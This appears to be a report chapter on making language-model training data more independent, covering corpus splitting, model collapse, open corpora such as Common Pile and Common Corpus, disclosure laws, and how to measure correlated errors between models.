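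Hedden and Raghavan also object to the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Separate rankings change who those ten are. If each firm instead accepts everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, a person whom one firm wrongly rejects may pass at another without taking anyone else's place. A bank with enough money to lend to every applicant it approves is closer to this case. Independent data would therefore do more to reduce the number of people wrongly refused loans than the number left without jobs.

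## Ways to make training data more independent

A developer can make a model's training data more independent in five main ways. Each leaves the model with something in common with other models, and their costs differ greatly.

| Option | What it separates | What stays in common | Main cost | How to check the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide one corpus among several models | Documents, or whole websites | The archive, the filter, and errors that many sites repeat | Less text for each model | Search for near-copies across the parts |
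| Filter the same archive differently | The choice of pages | The crawl and its gaps | Building and testing a filter | Run both filters on one unfiltered sample |
| Run a separate crawl | Which pages the crawler fetches, and when | Popular sites and widely copied text | Bandwidth, storage and blocked sites | Search for near-copies in the usual corpora |
| Add sources outside the crawl | Publishers and types of document | Wikipedia, computer code and processing tools | Years of collecting, and often lower test scores | Trace every source and tool |
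| Use other languages and countries | Authors and institutions | Translations and international databases | Little text and weaker software | Look for translated and machine-written text |

These checks compare only the data. To find out whether the models also fail more independently, the developer has to count how often they get the same questions wrong.

### Dividing one corpus among several models

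The simplest option is to split a corpus into parts and train a separate model on each. Suppose a medical website gives the wrong dose of a drug on 10,000 pages. Splitting the corpus randomly into four parts puts about 2,500 of those pages in each, so all four models can learn the error. Splitting it by website keeps all 10,000 pages in one part, but neither method helps if many websites repeat the mistake.

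Dividing the data may also help when models train on text written by models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that a model gets worse if it trains repeatedly on its own output, an effect they called model collapse. The model seldom produces rare information, so the next round's training text lacks some of it, and the model can't recover it from that text.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist this decline better than one. Their experiment had five steps:

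1. Take 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2, each with about 125 million parameters.
2. Divide 0.8 million tokens from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, equally among the copies, and train each copy on its part.
3. Give each model the real passages from its part, 128 tokens at a time, and have it write a continuation of the same length.
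4. Pool and shuffle all the continuations, divide them equally among the models, and train the models on them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the models have trained for ten rounds, the first on human text and the rest on model output.

After each round, Hodel and West measured the models' average perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first, with the lowest average over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2, but then it got worse quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best with both OPT and GPT-2. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only 50,000 tokens, but it improved over the rounds. When the researchers extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

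They suggest two reasons. The first is that a model learns little from text it wrote, but the same text may be new to a model that trained on different articles. The second is that dividing the data gives each model less text, which does less harm once the text has become poor. This second reason doesn't involve models correcting each other, and it is unlikely to explain the whole result. In a further test, two models that started with different parts of Wikitext2 had lower perplexity in every round than two that started with the same part, although each model had the same amount of text.

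Hodel and West also varied the main experiment:

- **Larger models.** With about 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, mainly because single models collapsed faster.
- **More data.** Using all 2.1 million tokens of Wikitext2 had mixed effects. It raised the best number for the larger OPT model in shorter runs, but lowered it for GPT-2.
- **Fresh human text.** Replacing 10% of the model output with real Wikitext2 text in each round helped, especially with a single model. The best number of models hardly changed.
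- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how randomly a model picks each token, and the main experiment used zero. A temperature of 0.5 made almost no difference. A temperature of 1 helped a single model slightly, and a temperature of 2 badly hurt the larger groups. Again, the best number hardly changed.
- **Different model families.** One OPT model paired with one GPT-2 model did better than two of the same kind.

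The experiment is good evidence that dividing data can slow collapse when small models are trained mostly on their own output, but weak evidence about today's developers, who train models thousands of times larger and can filter synthetic text or add far more than 10% human text. All the copies also began with the same pretraining, so their data was never fully separate. Perplexity was the only measure of performance, so it is unknown whether the models made different factual mistakes or would have been useful for checking one another.

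### New filters and new crawls

Filtering the same archive differently is usually cheaper than collecting new text. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on different corpora. Three of the corpora come from Common Crawl but use different quality filters. The table compares the models after each was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

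| Corpus | Average of 11 tests | Common-sense questions | Predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64% | 47% | 70% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 60% | 23% | 58% |

The models clearly have different strengths, which makes them more likely to miss different questions too. Nemotron-CC's lead on the common-sense questions, though, may come from instruction-style text, which not every corpus contains. But none of these filters can add pages that Common Crawl never fetched.

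A separate crawl can make training data more independent, but matching Common Crawl's scale is hard. Its November 2026 crawl fetched about 1,800 pages a second for two weeks. Crawling selected sites is much more practical and can find a lot of text that the usual corpora lack, as the crawl of German academic websites did.

New crawlers also face more restrictions than older ones did. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that by 2024 websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A new crawler that respects such terms will miss pages that older archives already hold, so its corpus would be more independent partly because it lacks good text that those archives contain.

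### Common Pile

The largest open alternatives to web corpora were created to provide text with clear licenses, and their independence from Common Crawl was mostly a side effect.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates, old books and transcripts of 1.1 million videos. The team left out text written by language models because its legal status is unclear, which also removes one way teacher models can influence a corpus. The work took two years and involved more than a dozen institutions, according to EleutherAI's announcement.

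To test the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each. The model trained on Common Pile text beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus, on every test. The model trained on FineWeb beat it on most tests, but the Common Pile model did better on exam questions and school science. It did worse on everyday common sense, probably because Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

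The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half the tests, but those models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better on most tests. Common Pile was also rather small for the second Comma model, so the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

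Common Pile still shares several components with web corpora. Part of its text comes from 52 Common Crawl snapshots, from which the team kept pages with open licenses. They cleaned this text with DCLM's quality classifier, though at a very low threshold, and processed most of the corpus with Dolma's software. The code in Common Pile comes from the Stack v2, which other projects also use.

### Common Corpus

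Langlais and colleagues describe a version of Common Corpus with about 2 trillion tokens, and Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* reports that a later release has 2.27 trillion. The corpus draws heavily on government documents, scientific papers, code, and digitized books and newspapers, many of them from the 19th century or earlier.

Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains and found that less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. This is a good sign, but FineWeb has far more than 1,000 domains, and the smaller ones may overlap more. Different pages can also contain the same claims. For example, web crawlers often fetch the summary of a scientific paper where Common Corpus has the full PDF, so a false result in the summary could reach both corpora.

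The two alternatives, Common Corpus and Common Pile, are not fully independent of each other, because both include Wikipedia, StackExchange and code from the Stack. Common Corpus also took a collection of StackExchange questions directly from the Pile. Langlais and colleagues corrected scanning errors in Common Corpus with a model built on Meta's Llama 3, which could rewrite badly damaged passages. Any mistakes it added would come from a model trained partly on web text.

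The evidence on performance is less encouraging. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on Common Corpus scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, about the same as the 79.9% scored by Google's Gemma 3 1B. It scored 52.6% on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where Gemma scored 59.4% and guessing would give 50%. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus alone is large enough to train only small models.

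### Lower scores, and one way to raise them

Nezhurina and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, because they trained the same kind of model on 300 billion tokens from each corpus.

| Corpus | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% |
| MixtureVitae | 56% |
| Common Pile, as filtered for Comma | 50% |
| Common Corpus, English part | 47% |

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus with carefully chosen licenses that seems to keep up with web text. Its sources include web pages from Nemotron-CC, code from the Stack, and large amounts of synthetic instructions and reasoning, so it outperforms the other two corpora while using many of the same components as other developers. Its high average also depends on two tests that reward text in the style of instructions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59%.

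The 13-billion-parameter model talkie is near the opposite extreme. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it only on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It can't have learned a modern website's errors in pretraining, but that text also contains no modern medicine, so the model would be useless for checking a prescription. Even talkie isn't completely separate from other models, because its developers used another language model as a judge in post-training, according to its Hugging Face page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*.

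### Other languages and countries

Text in another language usually comes from different authors and publishers and reflects different local concerns. Common Corpus has at least a billion tokens in each of 33 languages, and its latest release adds material from Asia, Africa and Brazil. *The German Commons* (2025) collected 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, only 13% of which came from the web.

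Usable text is often hard to find. Langlais and colleagues cite an audit of multilingual datasets in which many had less than 50% usable text and 15 sources had none. Most tools for cleaning text also work worse outside English.

Text in different languages can come from the same source. Common Corpus includes Wikidata, a database of facts, converted into simple sentences in about 300 languages. If Wikidata gives the wrong birthplace for a composer, the error can appear in Greek, Polish and Hindi at once. Text translated from English, as in NVIDIA's Indian-language data, has the same problem. Developers should therefore look for text that people originally wrote in each language.

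The first corpus may also contain some of the second language. One of Nezhurina and colleagues' models, trained on mainly English text, scored above chance on reading tests in several other languages. Skills may have carried over from English, or the language filter may have let through some text in those languages.

### The paradox of mixing

Once new sources exist, every developer has a good reason to use all of them. Mansour and Heckel found that a model trained on a mixture of seven corpora predicted varied text better than any model trained on only one of them. Langlais and colleagues suggest using Common Corpus alongside existing datasets. But if every developer adds the same sources, their models will become more alike, even as each one improves.

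In the earlier example, three developers' corpora each have an independent 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. If the developers pool their corpora, we can assume that each model learns the version of the fact that appears in at least two of the three.

| Training data | A given model is wrong | At least one is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses its own corpus | 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
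| All three use the same mixture | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Mixing makes each model much more accurate because the two correct corpora outweigh the wrong one. It also makes the chance that all three models are wrong 28 times as high.

A user who can run all three models might do better with separate corpora. The majority answer would be wrong 2.8% of the time, the same as with the mixture, but the separate models would disagree in 27% of cases, and the user could look those up. Models trained on the mixture always agree, so the user gets no warning of an error. Someone who can run only one model is better off with the mixture.

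Developers could compromise by sharing only part of their training data. If four developers each take 70% of their text from their own corpus and 10% from each of the other three, any two of them share 40% of their mixture instead of 100%. This probably limits the spread of ordinary errors, because the rest of the text can outweigh them. It protects less against planted text, because adding clean text may not dilute its effect.

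### When splitting wastes data

The case against splitting is that models learn more from more text. Hodel and West's single model did best while the training text was human-written, and most developers still train mainly on human-written text. Divided among four developers, the 25 trillion tokens that Marin gathered would come to about 6 trillion each, less than half the minimum that recent open models use. Four weaker models may also fail together more often because each fails more often.

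Nezhurina and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much performance a small model loses when trained on less data or different data. With FineWeb-Edu, training on 300 billion tokens instead of 1 trillion lowered the average score from 60% to 57%. Some of that loss came from the shorter training, so a developer with a smaller share of the data could recover part of it by repeating the text. Switching to Common Pile or Common Corpus at 300 billion tokens lowered the score by a further 7 or 10 points. Splitting a web corpus therefore reduces performance less than replacing it, but probably adds less independence.

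Pooling the data is better if people will use one model at a time, if text is scarce, or if the parts would be random samples of the same websites. Splitting it makes sense if people will compare the models' answers, each part is large enough to train a good model, and the parts come from different sources. Splitting is also more attractive if developers expect to train repeatedly on model output with little new human text.

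Small languages rarely have enough text to divide among developers. German has far more text than most languages, yet dividing the 154 billion tokens of *The German Commons* among four developers would leave each with under 40 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 2 billion parameters.

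## Deciding what to share and what to diversify

People who build open corpora and people who study how models fail tend to give different advice about pooling data. Much of the disagreement disappears when the choice between sharing and diversifying is made separately for each layer, from the raw archive to the test questions.

### The positions

Baack and colleagues, writing for Mozilla and EleutherAI, want to improve a small number of common datasets because they don't want a handful of companies to control research on language models, and they think smaller developers need open text to build on. EleutherAI goes further and wants standard "default" datasets that researchers reuse for years, because models are easier to compare if they learned from the same text. It also wants those defaults to be openly licensed, since several organizations had hoped to use the Pile but couldn't for legal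 or ethical reasons. The best argument for this position is that if a small team gives up a shared corpus, it will usually end up with a worse one of its own.

Other researchers give reasons to keep models and their data distinct. Hodel and West's experiment on model collapse and Cohen and colleagues' theory both generally support training each model on its own part of the data. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that competing firms can all choose the same tool and be worse off for it. Their result suggests the strongest argument on this side, that models won't become diverse by themselves. Each developer gains by adding the best text available, and nobody is responsible for how many models end up with the same flaw. But the evidence comes from small models and from theory about simpler decisions, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt some of the criticism of monoculture.

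The middle position is to share some layers and vary others. Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM competition already does this, since only the selection of text differs. The position also fits the advice of Baack and colleagues, who write that the goal should be common standards for handling data, not a "perfect" dataset, and who want builders to publish their tools. It seems the most sensible position because EleutherAI's argument is mainly about research models that people want to compare, while the case for distinct data is mainly about models that people use side by side.

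### Who pays for common data

Economists expect public goods to be underfunded, because people can benefit without paying. Suppose a repair to a corpus costs $200,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of 20 developers. Together they would gain $1 million, but no developer has a reason to pay the full cost alone, and each can hope that the others will pay.

A few backers carry much of the cost, mainly the Elbaz family foundation and Amazon for Common Crawl, and AI2, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the European Union for the large open corpora. NVIDIA sells chips for training models, so it probably gains when good data is free. None of these backers owes other users anything, and any could stop. Baack and colleagues point out that builders who give their data away can't rely on ordinary business models. They want public money to cover at least part of the cost, and ask whether something like Wikimedia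 Enterprise, which sells companies a more convenient way to use Wikipedia's content, could supply the rest.

Maintaining an old corpus is also less rewarding than releasing a new one, which comes with a paper, a name and a chart of higher test scores. Deleting bad documents brings few citations and means admitting a fault. LAION spent eight months on a corrected dataset whose main improvement was the removal of material from the original.

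Duplicated work can also waste money. At $2 per GPU-hour, NVIDIA's translations into Indian languages would cost roughly $910,000. If ten teams repeated the job with the same Gemma model, they would spend $9.1 million and get ten sets of translations with much the same mistakes. Ten teams using ten different models might spend as much, but the mistakes in their translations would be partly independent.

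### The shrinking supply of web text

The Data Provenance Initiative's *Consent in Crisis* gave an early warning in 2024, when it estimated that websites' terms restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Pressure to restrict crawling has continued, most visibly in the American publishers' letter to Common Crawl in June 2026. Non-profit archives get caught up in the dispute with AI companies because, as Baack and colleagues explain, the usual tools let a website decide who may crawl it but not what they may do with the text. Many owners therefore block everyone, including archives that researchers use.

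Some volunteers have also become more cautious. More than half a million people have contributed to Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that some contributing communities began to ask who benefits when powerful companies absorb open data. Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025, lets contributors share openly, require attribution, allow only research or education, exclude some regions, or ask for payment. These choices are fairer to contributors, but a developer who combines hundreds of such collections will have to follow many different terms.

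It's hard to say how much text has become unavailable. Common Crawl still fetched 2.20 billion pages in November 2026, so the page count alone doesn't show a collapse. The losses may be concentrated among news publishers and large forums, whose text is hard to replace. Big companies can buy some of it through exclusive licenses, which EleutherAI says cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Open developers will have to rely more on Wikipedia, government documents and openly licensed code, which most of them already use. Open corpora could therefore become more alike as the web closes, even if nobody intends it.

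### What leading developers don't publish

Comparing two corpora requires some access to them, and outsiders have almost none for the leading models. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 could share nearly all of their web text or much less than people assume.

Disclosure has also declined among models that anyone can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Trained annotators checked what was known about the training data of 2,875 of the most popular models.

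| Share of downloads | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The figures are weighted by downloads, so they partly reflect a change in what people use. Before 2023, most downloads were of small models that classify text or convert it into numbers, and their makers usually named their data. Since then, people have moved to image generators and large language models. Users are now less likely to be able to inspect the data behind the model they download, but this doesn't show that individual developers became more secretive. The figures also leave out closed models.

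### What the new laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details. A separate California law, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 items that developers must cover.

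| | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets | Sources or owners |
| Websites the developer crawled | Top 10% of domain names by amount of content, fewer for small companies | No list |
| Synthetic data | Names of the teacher models, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Amount of data | One of three very broad ranges | Number of data points, in general ranges |
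| Exact mix of sources | No | No |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |
| Status in late 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force, with a court challenge pending |

The EU summary could be useful for judging the risk of common failure. If two companies listed their main domains, anyone could count how many they shared, and the names of their teacher models would reveal some common teachers. But the size ranges provide little information. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, were both in the top range of more than 10 trillion tokens.

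Compliance has been poor so far. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports that in early August most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with another 46 apparently missing. Small open developers such as the French company Pleias got the best grades, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly got around C for transparency.

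Some of the gaps may close. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

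California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn it. A federal judge refused to block it in March. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI has posted a description of its training data that covers its systems together and names only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. A customer can't tell from this whether OpenAI's models share a particular source with anyone else's.

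xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. If that is true, disclosure might make corpora more alike, because companies would copy each other's best sources. It would still let customers see the overlap, which they can't do now. Another option would be for companies to give a trusted auditor coded lists of their web addresses. Cryptographers have methods for counting the items that two lists share without revealing the rest, so the auditor could publish the overlap and nothing else.

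*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. For assessing the risk of common failure, the most useful additional disclosures would be the Common Crawl versions used, the filters applied, and the share of training data that came from each teacher model.

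### A decision for each layer

For each layer of the data, a developer or funder can ask three questions:

1. Is a flaw here easy to find?
2. Is it easy to correct?
3. Is it harmful mainly when all the models fail?

Sharing a layer makes sense when people can find and correct its flaws, and some of the savings should go to upkeep. Diversifying is better when flaws are hard to find or correct and the harm comes mainly when all models fail. If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, it is better to use the best-checked version available, even if everyone else uses it too.

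| Layer | Easy to find? | Easy to correct? | Harmful mainly when all fail? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw archive | Leaked passwords are, missing websites aren't | Only in later crawls | Usually | Share, and add smaller crawls |
| Audit tools | False alarms are, missed defects aren't | Yes | Yes | Share, and check samples another way |
| Removal lists | Wrong entries are, missing ones aren't | Yes | No | Share |
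| Quality filters | No | For the next model | Usually | Diversify |
| Teacher models | Often not | No | Usually | Diversify |
| Evaluation data | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Share one set and keep another private |

Missing websites are hard to notice, which is a reason to diversify the raw archive, but few organizations could afford a second Common Crawl. It makes more sense to share the archive and pay for smaller crawls that start from independent lists, as the German academic crawl did.

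Removal lists are the clearest case for sharing. A single model that has learned from illegal images or leaked personal data can do harm, so developers gain nothing by keeping different lists. The same applies to filters for dangerous biology. There is more reason to vary quality filters, because a useful medical page that one filter discards may remain in a corpus made with another.

Teacher models are probably the best place to start diversifying. A teacher's consistent mistakes are hard to spot, and correcting them means regenerating the data and retraining. But developers can fairly easily change the teacher before training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.5 Super. They should also check who trained the new teacher and on what, since two teachers can derive from the same earlier model.

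Shared test questions are necessary for comparing models, and public ones are easier to correct because many people look at them. But public questions leak into training data, and a whole field can choose its data filters to suit one test. A private set that measures the same skills partly protects against both problems.

### A funder with ten million dollars

A foundation with $10 million would probably do more good by paying for work that others neglect than by training models or building another English web corpus. Three training runs the size of AI2's largest Olmo 3 would leave little money for staff, and open developers already have more than 25 trillion tokens. The budget below is illustrative and assumes that each full-time maintainer costs $200,000 a year.

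| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Test whether models trained on separate data fail separately | $1 million |
| Pay three people for five years to repair common corpora and keep removal lists | $3 million |
| Audit text in 30 languages with native speakers, at $50,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Collect text from outside the usual crawls | $3 million |
| Hold in reserve until the test is finished | $1.5 million |

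The test should come first because its result affects how to spend the rest of the money. Training five 6.9-billion-parameter models on each of 12 corpora would cost about $444,000 at DataComp-LM's prices, leaving more than half of the first million dollars for building the corpora, post-training and staff.

Several facts would change the budget:

- **Separate sources barely reduce joint failures.** If they remove less than a tenth of the joint failures above chance, the foundation should collect less new text and study filters and teachers instead. If they remove a third, it should put the reserve into new sources.
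- **Common Crawl loses its main donor.** Keeping the archive running would then come before almost everything else, because so many corpora depend on it.
- **Publishers force large removals.** The foundation should move money toward digitizing public-domain books and buying licenses that let everyone use the text.
- **Companies start to pay for maintenance.** The foundation could then spend most of the $3 million for maintainers on languages that companies have little reason to support.

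The foundation should also require grantees to publish the exact versions they worked on and keep them available. Otherwise the next funder may have to pay for the same repair.

### A team training one model

Suppose a small team wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model for general use, and most people will use it without other models. The team should share nearly everything. It should combine several good open corpora, apply the latest removal lists, search for test questions, and read a few hundred documents. It should also record which dataset versions and teacher models it used, which takes almost no effort and will help anyone who later wants to pair the model with another. Paying extra for unusual data makes sense only if it improves the model, since someone who uses only one model doesn't benefit when its mistakes differ from those of other models.

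The answer changes if a hospital plans to use the model to check prescriptions suggested by another company's model. The team should ask which teachers and medical sources that company used, choose different ones, and add medical text from outside the usual web corpora. The company may refuse to answer, but the team can still measure shared errors without access to its training data by testing both models on the same questions.

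For example, suppose the hospital's current model gets 100 of 2,000 test cases wrong, and the team has two candidates for checking it.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases wrong | 100 | 160 |
| Wrong on the same cases as the current model | 60 | 30 |
| Errors the candidate could catch | 40 | 70 |
| Correct answers it would wrongly dispute | 40 | 130 |

Although candidate A is the better model on its own, candidate B would be more useful as a checker because it leaves 30 errors that both models make, compared with 60 for A. However, staff would have to review about 200 disagreements with B, compared with 80 with A, not counting cases where both models are wrong in different ways. If pharmacists have no time to review the extra cases, the hospital may be better off with A.

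Three other facts could change the team's choice. If the team can't check its own medical text properly, a well-audited shared source may be safer, even for a second opinion. If the model will work in Slovak or Nepali, there may not be enough text for a separate corpus, so varying the teacher is more realistic. If the main danger is a model leaking patients' records, a second model adds another chance of a leak, however different its training data.

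The hospital should repeat the test whenever either company updates its model, because the new version may have been trained using the same teacher model as the one it is supposed to check.
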